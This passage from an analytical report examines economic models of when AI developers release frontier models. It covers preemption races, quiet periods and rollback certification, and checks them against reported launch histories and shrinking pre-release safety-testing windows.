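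S2 has a different weakness, because benchmark scores have a ceiling. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the best system had reached 97% by September 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of repairing real software. OpenAI had stopped using the test in February. Scores that bunch near 100% form a plateau whether or not any company has a target in mind. A good test of S2 would need a benchmark on which scores could still rise.

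S4 follows only partly from the model. The invented lab's index is near 90 just before a pivot and 70 just after it. Patches are triggered at 40, so they are more likely after the pivot than before. But a patch leaves the index at 55, which is even closer to the trigger. The next patch should therefore take longer after a pivot than after another patch, whereas Buhai expects a burst of quick patches after a major release. Such a burst is easy to explain without the model, since a new product has more undiscovered faults.

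S5 may be the hardest to test. Finding the cut-off requires knowing how fast buyers' beliefs rise, how much they value quality and how heavily they discount the future, and companies publish none of this. Testing S3 requires enough companies that differ in how much debt they have and how easily they can reverse an update. With only a few frontier developers, one unusual company could decide the result.

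### Has anyone run the tests?

Buhai has not run these tests and describes the empirical part of the paper as a blueprint for later work. Nobody else appears to have run them either. EconPapers, a catalogue of economics research, listed no citations of Buhai's *Real Option AI* in February 2026, and a June copy of the paper's record in IDEAS, another catalogue, listed none. Catalogues can miss recent work, but a published test would probably have cited the paper.

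Some research comes close to testing S1. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines share prices around 29 frontier model releases and finds that companies more exposed to AI outperformed less exposed ones. Buhai deliberately excludes what investors thought, but the paper's list of release dates could be useful for testing S1. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) compares what developers disclosed about pretraining across 41 entries from 17 model families, and finds that later releases did not consistently maintain or extend earlier disclosure. It records what was public when the researchers looked, which may include documents added after launch, so a test of S1 would need archived pages to establish what each company had published by which date.

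Patches are even harder to count than launches. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public records of nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Eight kept release notes, but these covered launches and price changes much better than changes to the behaviour of existing models. Only two companies flagged changes relevant to safety. A company can alter a model's instructions or safety filters without changing the name customers see. If it announces such changes mainly when a new model is getting attention, S4 would appear true simply because the other patches were missing from the record.

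Abraham and Bucknall relied on one person to score the companies, with a co-author checking the evidence, so the exact counts are less secure than the general pattern. That pattern is also a problem for Buhai's theory, which assumes that outsiders can see the publication clock, when they often can't even see that the product has changed. When a company says nothing, its customers have to guess whether it is preparing a release, has bad results or simply has no news. Buhai leaves the hidden clock, which is the normal case, to future work.

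The launch of GPT-6 Astra doesn't fit S1 well, because OpenAI warned the public about the model almost four weeks beforehand. A single launch can't refute a prediction about averages, and OpenAI may have published less than usual in other ways. Still, the launch suggests that a developer worried about a dangerous model may have reasons to say more before releasing it.

### One index for performance and safety

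The model has no separate variable for danger. A safety report and a coding score are both noisy readings of z, and a higher z is always better for buyers, so Buhai's company can't have an excellent product that is also unsafe. If a new AI model is better at finding flaws in software, the change in z can represent progress or added risk, but not both.

Performance and safety sometimes improve together. Kadam found that, among thirteen current models, those with greater general ability wrote more secure code. But in one benchmark, frontier systems produced code that worked but was insecure on about four in ten tasks. A single index would hide this difference between working code and secure code. The proposed measure of spread has the same fault, because it puts coding accuracy, speed and safety fixes on a common scale and then pools them.

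This matters most for Buhai's policy proposals. The first would let companies declare short quiet periods before releases if they announced the rule in advance, limited the total time and did not all go quiet at once. Regulators would control how often companies published, but not what they published. Buhai argues that companies would make cleaner decisions and buyers would lose almost nothing. But this calculation excludes harm to anyone else. Safety advisories count as publications in this model, so a quiet period could block safety information just before a release, when it is most useful to outsiders. Any such rule would at least need an exception for evidence of danger.

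The second proposal is to certify that companies can undo a release. Inspectors would check how quickly a company could return to an earlier version, whether it could isolate a faulty part and whether outsiders could audit the process. Lenders might then give a certified company more time to complete a pivot. Certification would do little for published weights, but it has a better foundation than the first proposal because being able to withdraw a model is valuable even if Buhai's account of silence is wrong.

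Finally, the lab in the model has no rivals, so the invented lab can watch its index rise from May to August without releasing anything. If a rival launched a better model in June, the lab's product would look worse without having changed. Treating that launch as another random shock to z would miss that the rival chooses its date, possibly in response to the lab. A rival could infer from the lab's visible silence in November that a release was probably near, and launch first. Buhai lists competition between several companies as an extension. Until someone adds it, the model's triggers apply only to a company that can wait for them without worrying about rivals.

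## Why would a rival make a developer release sooner, or later?

A developer that expects a rival to launch may release sooner to be first, or wait and let the rival discover the problems. Economists have studied the rush to release for longer, starting with models of when firms adopt new technology in general.

### Why does each firm go a little earlier?

In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) consider firms choosing when to adopt a new technology. Waiting makes adoption cheaper, but the first firm to adopt earns extra profit until the other follows. Suppose a firm with no rival would adopt in year ten. If it has a rival, adopting first in year ten is more profitable than adopting second, so the rival has a reason to adopt in year nine. That gives the original firm a reason to adopt in year eight, and so on. The adoption date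 stops getting earlier when the added cost of adopting early cancels the gain from being first, so the leader earns no more than the follower.

But Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt late together, which is the best outcome they can share. The gain can be this small when each firm would quickly follow the other. Two AI developers with finished models might both hold back for this reason if each could launch within days of the other. But each has to believe that the other is ready, because there is more to gain from going first when a rival would be slow to follow.

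### A race in numbers

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, applies the same logic to frontier models. Two firms start work at the same time, and each releases one model. The first to release gets a fixed share of the market and the second gets the rest. In Qi's worked example, a model's quality after time t is 1 − e^(−t), which starts at zero and approaches 1, and future profit loses value at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. Before the firms divide the market, a model released at time t is therefore worth:

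V(t) = e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t))

A firm with no rival keeps working until quality is growing at only 10% per unit of time, because after that, further delay lowers the model's value more than the improvement raises it. The firm therefore releases at t = 2.40, when quality is 0.91 and the model is worth 0.715.

If the first firm to release gets 60% of the market, the other has no reason to hurry once it has lost the chance to be first. It releases at t = 2.40 and earns 40% of 0.715, or 0.286. Going first is worth 0.6 × V(t), which reaches 0.286 at about t = 0.72. Each firm would rather follow until that date and lead after it, so the first release comes at 0.72, when quality is only 0.51.

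| First mover's share | First release | Quality at first release | Each firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (order makes no difference) | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.358 |
| 51% | 1.67 | 0.81 | 0.350 |
| 55% | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.322 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.286 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.215 |

The second row is surprising because an advantage of just one percentage point brings the first release forward by almost a third, from 2.40 to 1.67. V(t) is nearly flat around its peak, so releasing this early lowers the model's value by only 4%, and a slightly larger share of the market makes up for that. The last column shows that both firms earn less as the advantage of going first grows.

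Qi states that both firms release together at 0.72, which can't be right. They would split the market and earn about 0.238 each, but either could earn 0.286 by waiting until 2.40. Qi's own first lemma also rules out a joint release before 2.40. One firm should lead and the other follow, and since both roles earn the same, neither firm minds which it gets. In *Quick or Persistent?* (2015), which analyses a more general game of this kind, each firm becomes the leader with probability one half when leading and following are equally profitable. However, *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2014) points out that firms will wait for the critical date only if they are certain that they won't both move at once. Real developers can hardly be certain of that.

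The mistake matters because Qi predicts that releases will cluster, and presents four launches in November 2025 as the most striking confirmation. Once corrected, the two-firm model predicts a long gap, from 0.72 to 2.40, so a cluster is not evidence for Qi's model. Clusters could still come from a race among three or more firms. If two of them are racing hard for second place, the first mover's lead is so short that releasing before them may not be worthwhile. Developers might also be reacting to the same news.

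### What if the better model wins?

In Qi's example, the second firm gets only 40% of the market even though its model is almost twice as good as the first firm's, because market share depends entirely on who came first. Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993), in *Better Late than Early*, let profits depend on the difference in quality instead, and found two possible outcomes. One is the familiar race. In the other, one firm launches a basic product early and has the market to itself for a while, while its rival keeps developing and later sells something better. The late firm earns more over its lifetime, and the early one launches when it would have if it had been sure of going first, so the rival doesn't make it hurry. In their worked example, this outcome occurs only if customers differ enough in how much they care about quality for both products to sell.

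Qi also assumes that each model stops improving once it is released. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep improving it, so launching early sacrifices less quality than the table suggests. That should make developers more willing to race, but customers would not have to keep using the early version.

Qi's more troubling assumption is about safety: harm falls as quality rises, and a perfectly developed model does no harm. This is reasonable for a model that gives wrong medical advice, since a better one makes fewer mistakes. But like Buhai's single index, it leaves out models that are dangerous because they are capable. In Qi's example, harm is (1 − quality)², which is 0.24 at the early date and 0.01 at the late one. Suppose instead that harm is capability multiplied by the share of dangers that the safeguards miss. If the safeguards miss half of them however long the firm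 works, harm is 0.26 at the early date and 0.45 at the late one, so the race leads to a safer release. If the safeguards improve as fast as capability does, harm is 0.25 early and 0.08 late, so the race leads to a more harmful release, as in Qi's example.

So whether a race makes a release more dangerous depends on what the developer would have done with the extra time. Losing weeks of testing and work on safeguards makes it more dangerous, but losing weeks that would have gone into making the model better at finding software flaws may not. This also weakens Qi's case for minimum quality standards as a remedy, because a model can meet them and still be dangerous.

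### Two firms that don't know whether their models are safe

Neither firm in Qi's model has anything to learn. Choi and colleagues add a second developer to their single-developer model, and each developer must choose between releasing now and testing first. If both firms are selling, they share the market equally, along with the liability for any harm. If only one releases in the first period and its model proves safe, it keeps a share k of the market in the second period, and the latecomer gets the rest.

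To see when this causes a race, suppose a model has a 30% chance of being unsafe, liability is three times one period's profit, and there are two periods that count equally. Suppose also that the private test is perfect and the two firms' technology is so similar that their models are either both safe or both unsafe. Selling to the whole market for one period then loses 0.2 of a period's profit on average (0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2). Because the test would reveal whether the models are safe without a release, the firms' combined profit would be highest if both waited, and each would earn 0.35.

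| First mover's later share | If the rival waits | If the rival releases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Release 0.22, wait 0.35 | Release 0.25, wait 0.28 | Both wait |
| 70% | Release 0.29, wait 0.35 | Release 0.25, wait 0.21 | Both wait or both release |
| 80% | Release 0.36, wait 0.35 | Release 0.25, wait 0.14 | Both release |

If the first firm to release gets an 80% share, each firm releases early whatever the other does, and both end up with 0.25 instead of the 0.35 they would get if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. The gain from going first is the chance that both models are safe times the extra share, or 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is slightly more than the first-period loss of 0.2.

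The middle row shows what Choi and colleagues call a race driven by fear of missing out. Neither firm would release early if it expected the other to wait. But if its rival releases, a firm does better to release too, because it avoids arriving late and bears only half of the first-period loss, since it serves only half of the market. The outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other, so a false rumour of a rival's launch could start a race that neither firm wants.

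This effect depends on liability shrinking with market share, which won't be true of every danger. If a terrorist needs only one model to make a weapon, a developer with half of the market may be as likely to supply that model as one with all of it. If each firm had to pay in full for an unsafe model even when both were selling, each would lose 0.2 if both released early. In the middle row, a firm would therefore wait even after its rival had released. In the bottom row, one firm would release and the other would wait.

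Similar technology makes a race more likely when tests are good, because a firm with a safe model can expect its rival to have one too and so has more reason to release first. If the two risks were independent, both models would be safe only 49% of the time. The gain from going first with an 80% share would fall from 0.21 to about 0.15, and the firms would be in the fear-of-missing-out case instead of a certain race.

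### Letting the rival go first

If private tests are poor, similar technology has the opposite effect, because a rival's launch shows a developer whether its own model is safe, while the rival bears the risk. With a first mover's share of 60% and a perfect test, both firms waited. If the test catches only 80% of unsafe models and both firms wait, each earns only 0.19, because dangerous models sometimes get through. A firm that releases alone earns 0.22, so one of them should release. The other should wait and watch, because it earns 0.28 by following and only 0.25 by releasing at the same time.

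A slightly better test can make things worse. If it catches 85% of unsafe models, each firm earns 0.225 when both wait, slightly more than the 0.22 from releasing alone, so neither goes first. Yet the two firms would earn 0.50 in total if one released early, compared with 0.45 if both wait. Each would prefer that the other release first. Choi and colleagues found that as the chance of an unsafe model rises, the typical problem changes from a race to release to too little early release. Once the danger is great enough, no firm would release early, with or without a rival.

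Real launches reveal less than the ones in this theory, and two AI models trained in similar ways may still have different flaws. But a follower can learn other things from a rival's launch, such as how officials will respond. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports OpenAI's announcement that the US government had asked it to stagger the release of its new model. The government had already cut off Fable 5 by then, so OpenAI had seen what could happen to a developer that went straight to the public.

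### Do more rivals make the race worse?

Qi also extends the model to more than two firms and concludes that each additional firm brings the first release forward. If the first mover keeps 60% of the market and two followers get 20% each, the first release comes at about 0.28, compared with 0.72 for two firms. This follows almost entirely from how Qi divides the market. The leader gets one and a half times as much as a follower when there are two firms, but three times as much when there are three. If the ratio had stayed at one and a half, the first release would come at 0.72 however many firms there were. The timing depends on how much a follower loses by coming later, which adding competitors need not change.

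*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives a better reason to expect more danger from more firms. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

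They also found that each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that they do so "because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Whether giving every firm more resources is dangerous depends on the same critical level. The extra resources always bring AGI forward, but when there are few firms they can also make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of them on safety.

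This model describes how firms divide their budgets and has no release date. It is relevant to releases mainly because safety work takes time as well as money. Its single prize also poorly describes the current market, where several developers sell competing models and replace them every few months.

### Why would anyone deploy at an expected loss?

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, reaches a similar conclusion from options theory, which normally advises waiting when the outcome is very uncertain. Two countries are racing to deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost I, and with probability π its system is safe and worth V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each country D. In the extreme case, the country that comes second gets nothing even from a safe system:

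Value of leading = πV − (1 − π)D − I

Value of following = −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice. If V is 100, I is 10, π is 80% and D is 1,000, leading is worth −130 and following is worth −200, so each country would rather lead at an expected loss than let the other lead. If D were 10,000, leading would be worth −1,930 and following −2,000, so leading would still be better by 70. Waiting usually protects an investor from its own mistakes, but it doesn't here because the rival can make the same mistake and harm everyone.

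A country has more reason to lead if it trusts its own system more than its rival's. If it thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, following is worth −300 and the advantage of leading grows from 70 to 170. Disturbingly, the worse such a country expects a catastrophe to be, the more determined it is to get there first.

However, the catastrophe cancels out only if the rival is certain to deploy when the first country holds back. Suppose the rival would deploy with probability p, and nobody gains or loses anything if both hold back. Waiting is then worth −200p, and deploying is better only if p is above 65%. If D were 10,000, p would have to be above 96.5%. So a worse catastrophe encourages caution unless each side is almost sure that the other will deploy.

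In Tan's model, the race also ends if the second country gets enough of the benefits, which with these numbers means about 44%. A penalty above 350 that fell only on the leader would also end the race. The damage from an ordinary bad launch already falls mainly on the company responsible, which loses customers and may face lawsuits, so Tan's result fits a global catastrophe much better than a typical release.

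Rivals do not always destroy the value of waiting. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* studies two firms that add capacity in a growing market. When demand is volatile enough, the option to wait is worth more than the chance to go first. In the only equilibrium, both firms then wait and invest together at the date that is best for society. Tan's model gives a different answer because its follower receives almost nothing and still suffers from the leader's failures.

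### How long does a lead last?

All these races depend on an advantage to going first, and economists have mostly assumed its size. Choi and colleagues give several reasons why an early AI developer might keep its customers. Users supply data that helps improve the model, which attracts more users. A developer with a better model can use it to build the next one faster. Customers also find it hard to leave once an assistant has learned their habits or their company has built its work around it.

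The cost of switching is the most convincing of these three reasons, though it probably varies a good deal between customers. Qi expects it to be higher for businesses that connect their own software to a model than for people who use a chatbot. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the data advantage may be weak if rivals can get similar data or if learning soon levels off. The research advantage comes from finishing a model first and gives no reason to launch first, because a developer can use a model for research without releasing it. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Mythos Preview well before any customer did.

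Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has made a different argument for speed. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted on 26 June, he objected to the US government's limits on the release of GPT-5.6. Ball argues that developers recover much of the enormous cost of training in the few months after a model becomes broadly available. Then better models appear, competition increases and profit margins shrink, so "every week of delay" eats into a narrow window. If the window lasted three months and sales were even, each lost week would cost about 8% of the revenue from it. Ball is not a neutral observer, since he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he was going to build a policy team at OpenAI, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

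Ball's argument is a reason to avoid delay whether or not the developer beats a rival. If the revenue window is short, launching a day earlier earns one more day of sales. In Qi's model, the order matters, because launching one day before a competitor permanently wins an extra tenth of the market. The two arguments also weaken each other. If customers leave as soon as a better model appears, the window is short, but going first hasn't locked them in. If they stay, going first is valuable, but the developer has longer to recover its costs. A delay may also improve the model enough to keep it competitive for longer, in which case the developer recovers some of the lost revenue at the end.

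Followers have caught up technically. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* described OpenAI's best model in the June preview as comparable to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had first given to partners in April. Qi mentions that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, matched OpenAI's o1 on key benchmarks in January 2025 at a fraction of the cost. Qi cites this as a cause of faster releases, but it is also a reason to doubt that an early lead is worth much. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start can drive rivals out of a patent race under some conditions. The outcome depends on whether a firm that is behind can leap ahead, as AI developers plainly can.

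The commercial evidence is thinner. According to Brevix's *AI / LLM Intelligence Briefing* (2026), an anonymous digest, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in May 2026 as the most valuable AI start-up, at about $965 billion. OpenAI had the first hugely popular chatbot, so launching first evidently did not secure a lasting lead in valuation. But a valuation reflects what investors expect, and OpenAI may still have kept many customers because it came first. It would be more useful to know how many customers a developer keeps because it launched a few weeks before a similar model. That is hard to observe because the developer that launches first often also has the better product.

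Even a brief lead could make a developer release sooner. If a first mover had 60% of the market for a tenth of the product's commercial life and half of it after that, it would have about 51% overall. In Qi's example, that is enough to bring the first release forward from 2.40 to 1.67. But Qi assumes that a developer gets the extra share even if it is ahead by only an instant. If customers barely notice a gap of a few days and a rival is ready to release that quickly, the lead may be worth nothing, and both developers can wait.

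## Have developers brought launches forward to beat rivals?

Showing that a developer launched early because of a rival requires knowing the planned date, the new date, and the reason for the change. Companies seldom publish any of this. Most of the evidence comes from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously, and the companies dispute some of it.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

The clearest and oldest case is ChatGPT. According to a Reuters investigation republished by Inside Retail, OpenAI officials at one point considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022 they heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Anthropic had trained one months earlier and held it back. Altman told staff to get a competing product ready as quickly as possible, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Reuters attributed the account to four people familiar with the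 matter. Both companies declined to comment on the rivalry between their chief executives.

If the account is right, a rumour brought the launch forward by about three and a half months. This is close to preemption as economists describe it, because OpenAI acted on the fear that Anthropic would soon have a product on sale, when it did not yet have one. But OpenAI had only considered the March date, not committed to it. Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, told CNBC that executives spent a whole meeting, weeks before the launch, debating whether to release the tool at all (OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch*). The rumour may have done more to end that debate than to change a plan.

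OpenAI also seems to have thought it was risking little by releasing ChatGPT. Willison (2025) quotes its president, Greg Brockman, telling Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it", and Altman announced ChatGPT as an "early demo". A company is more willing to release a product early if it expects few people to notice.

OpenAI apparently kept GPT-4 on its original schedule, despite the rumour that had led it to produce a less capable chatbot in two weeks. It finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it that month, but did not release it until 14 March 2023. GPT-4 then led Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines scores from many benchmarks, for roughly a year. No later model has led for much more than three months, so no developer since has had as much room to delay a release.

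### GPT-4o and a date that came first

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. Google had announced the date well in advance, so OpenAI could easily have chosen its launch day to draw attention away from the conference. Reporting on the launch documents that OpenAI set the date first and fitted the safety tests to it, but not that it chose the date because of Google.

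GPT-4o was the first big model to go through OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Testers completed the evaluations in one week despite complaints from employees, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal. OpenAI had reportedly sent invitations to the launch party before testing began (Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*). A member of the preparedness team admitted that the launch date had compressed the testing schedule, and said the team was "rethinking our whole way of doing it" (Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*). A company spokesman said the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that OpenAI had cut corners.

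OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes a much longer process, in which more than 100 outside testers had access to versions of the model from early March to late June. Both accounts can be true, because the outsiders tested unfinished versions for about ten weeks before the launch, while the one-week rush concerned the formal assessment of severe risks. Employees expected the model to pass, so the public was probably in little danger. But once a company has sent out party invitations, any test result is less likely to change its plans.

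Even if OpenAI did choose the date because of Google, it may not have released the model sooner than it otherwise would have. Choosing the day before a conference might make a launch a few days earlier or later, and a company with a model ready in April could have held it until then.

### From months of testing to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave safety testers from months to days (Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025)). One tester called this "reckless". City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, summarising the same report, named Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson referred it to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework.

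Published documents allow a partial check. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the pseudonymous miclchen used an AI model to collect what developers and testers had disclosed about outside access, then spot-checked the results. Where the documents give a starting date, the time before launch was:

| Model | Outside testing began | Launch | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
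| GPT-4 | August 2022 (recruiting) | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| GPT-4o | Early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | About 10 weeks |
| o1-preview and o1-mini | 28 August 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 15 days |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |
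| GPT-5.5 | 2 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 21 days |

The table supports the Financial Times's broad claim that testing time has fallen, but most of the fall had happened by September 2024. Since then the time has varied between one and four weeks without a clear trend, and OpenAI gave outside testers longer with GPT-5 than with the o1 models. Anthropic has the three shortest times, although the reports did not accuse it of rushing. The table includes only launches for which someone disclosed a date, and it covers outside testing, not the developers' own.

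A European code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most of these evaluations. Of the launches in the table since September 2024, only GPT-5's allowed that long. Because of the short window for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of the model. It expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time.

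Shorter testing would be expected in a race, but it has other causes too. Developers have automated many tests, and a company that releases a small improvement every month has less new to test each time than one that releases a big improvement every year. Cutting a test also brings the launch forward only if the test was delaying it. If engineers were still fixing the product, or the company was short of chips, cutting the test would have left the release date unchanged and the company knowing less about the model.

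### "Code red" and GPT-5.2

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and it took first place on several public rankings. On 1 December Altman sent staff a memo that declared a "code red" and called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, which would delay other projects (Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025)). Those included autonomous agents and advertising. Competition from Google therefore delayed some of OpenAI's products, whatever its effect on the next model.

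Later that week The Verge reported, in an article reposted by Awesome Capital (2025), that GPT-5.2 was ready. According to the report, OpenAI had planned to launch it later in December but moved the date forward to 9 December because of pressure from competitors. OpenAI did not respond in time for publication. It launched the model on 11 December.

At the launch, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, gave a different account. She told reporters that the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). She said the company had been building the model for many months. LexisNexis also reported that she denied the code red had sped up new GPT models.

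GPT-5.2 must have existed before the memo, as Simo's account implies, because selected customers had already been trying it for several weeks. But that does not contradict The Verge, which reported that OpenAI had brought forward the launch of a finished model. The Verge's sources were anonymous, while Simo spoke on the record and had an obvious interest in making the launch look planned. The sources named a launch date in advance and were off by only two days, which suggests that they had seen a real schedule but does not show that the launch was originally planned for later.

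If they were right, OpenAI gained perhaps a week or two, far less than with ChatGPT. Some employees reportedly asked for a delay so that they could improve the model (aggregoctt's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, a repost of a TechCrunch article). Altman later admitted that OpenAI had "screwed up" GPT-5.2's writing (Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*). He blamed a decision to put coding and reasoning first rather than a lack of time. On launch day he told CNBC that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI's figures less than the company had feared (IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* (2025)).

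Even if OpenAI brought GPT-5.2 forward, it did not preempt Google, which had already launched. In Qi's model, a developer that has lost the chance to be first stops hurrying. If OpenAI sped up after losing the lead, it probably believed that customers were leaving for the better model and would come back for an even better one. That belief fits Ball's argument about lost weeks of sales better than a race for permanent market share.

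### April 2026

By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI often launched models close together. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex both came out on 5 February, and Fortune (2026) called them "dueling releases". Claude Opus 4.7 followed on 16 April and GPT-5.5 on 23 April (Oxford e-Research Centre, *MondAI Roundup*, 2026). Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI ranking company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, "the bet will be that OpenAI is soon to follow and vice versa".

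OpenAI did not make GPT-5.5 in reply to Opus 4.7. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested two pre-release versions of it between 2 and 9 April, a week before Anthropic's launch. Fortune (2026) reports that the Bank of New York had also been testing it for weeks, alongside early versions of rivals' models. OpenAI could still have chosen the release date in response to Anthropic's launch. But no earlier release plan has been reported for GPT-5.5, as one has for GPT-5.2, and without one the seven-day gap between the launches is very weak evidence of motive.

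*The April 2026 frontier-model wave* (alckasoc, 2026) counts eight flagship launches between 12 and 30 April, by developers on three continents. Competition between Anthropic and OpenAI would not by itself explain why Mistral and xAI both launched on 30 April.

### How close together are launches?

Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, collected the dates of 67 flagship releases from seven developers between March 2023 and July 2026. The average number of days between releases has fallen every year:

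| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven developers | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| Anthropic alone | – | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| OpenAI alone | – | 103 | 52 | 35 |

Segreto notes that the first row exaggerates the change because more companies joined the market. The count also omits Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, so the true gap for that year is slightly shorter. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) used a wider definition and found 223 releases from ten developers by September 2026. But new models took the lead less often in 2026 than at the end of 2025. The typical gap between models that set a benchmark record, measured over five records at a time, fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026.

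When launches are this frequent, many will be close together by chance. Segreto gives a median gap of 7 days for 2026 and an average of 8. If the dates had been random, the median would have been about 5.5 days, because random dates bunch up and leave a few long gaps. So the launches were, if anything, slightly more evenly spread than random dates would be, although 22 gaps are too few to be sure.

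The same check works for Anthropic and OpenAI alone. Epoch AI lists seven Anthropic model releases between 1 January and 13 August 2026. In the same 225 days, OpenAI released four main models: GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Sixty of the 225 days, or 27%, were within a week of one of those four launches. If Anthropic had ignored OpenAI's launches, about two of its seven releases should have fallen on those days. The actual number was two, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the same pair that drew comment.

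Companies also favor similar weekdays for launches, which makes launching on the same day more likely. All four of the OpenAI launches fell on a Thursday, and six of Anthropic's seven fell on a Tuesday or Thursday.

Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen reasoning models set a new record on Epoch AI's index, ten of them from OpenAI. The two shortest gaps between records, which might suggest a race, both came when OpenAI overtook Google: o3 followed Gemini 2.5 Pro by 16 days, and GPT-5.2 Pro followed Gemini 3 Pro by 23. But by the second of these, OpenAI was setting a record about every two months, and Google happened to launch partway through. GPT-5.2 Pro came 65 days after OpenAI's own previous record, and the three intervals before that were 55, 58 and 61 days. OpenAI could still have moved a launch by a week or two, which is all that The Verge reported, but these intervals give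 no sign of a larger shift.

The autumn of 2026 looks more crowded. *AI's Biggest Labs Are Racing So Fast Buyers Can't Keep Up* (The Business Index, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all released major models in one week at the start of September. Anthropic and OpenAI were both in the news again on 22 September with cheaper and more powerful models (Campbell, *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, in the same week as two Gemini 4 models (*今週のAIニュース12選*, from the Japanese digest FORSMILE, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, in the same week as a third Gemini 4 model (FORSMILE, *今週のAIニュース9選*, 2026). This may be a real change, but journalists write about busy weeks and ignore quiet ones, so a list drawn from headlines will always look clustered.

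### Telling a race from a coincidence

Suppose two developers receive the same new generation of chips in the same quarter and train for about as long. They will finish at about the same time even if neither knows that the other exists. Conferences have a similar effect. Epoch AI dates new versions of Google's Gemini to 14 May 2024, 20 May 2025 and 19 May 2026, in each case around its developer conference. Anyone who saw only one of those years might take a launch by another company that week for a reply. These explanations do make different predictions, however:

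| Explanation | What else should happen |
|---|---|
| A race | Dates move after unexpected news about a rival, and finished models spend less time waiting for release |
| Shared hardware | Developers finish training together, and the wait before release stays the same |
| Conferences and habits | Launches return to the same week or weekday, and companies plan them long in advance |
| Faster development | Each developer launches more often, but no closer to its rivals than chance would put it |

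The evidence up to mid-August 2026 fits the last two rows best, but not every developer is speeding up. *Plotting AI model release cadence*, an analysis from June 2026, found that Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing more often but Google, Meta and DeepSeek were not. Competition between Anthropic and OpenAI could produce that pattern, but so could each company finding a faster way to build models. Segreto suggests that part of the pattern arose because developers stopped saving their improvements for one annual flagship and began selling them as they were ready.

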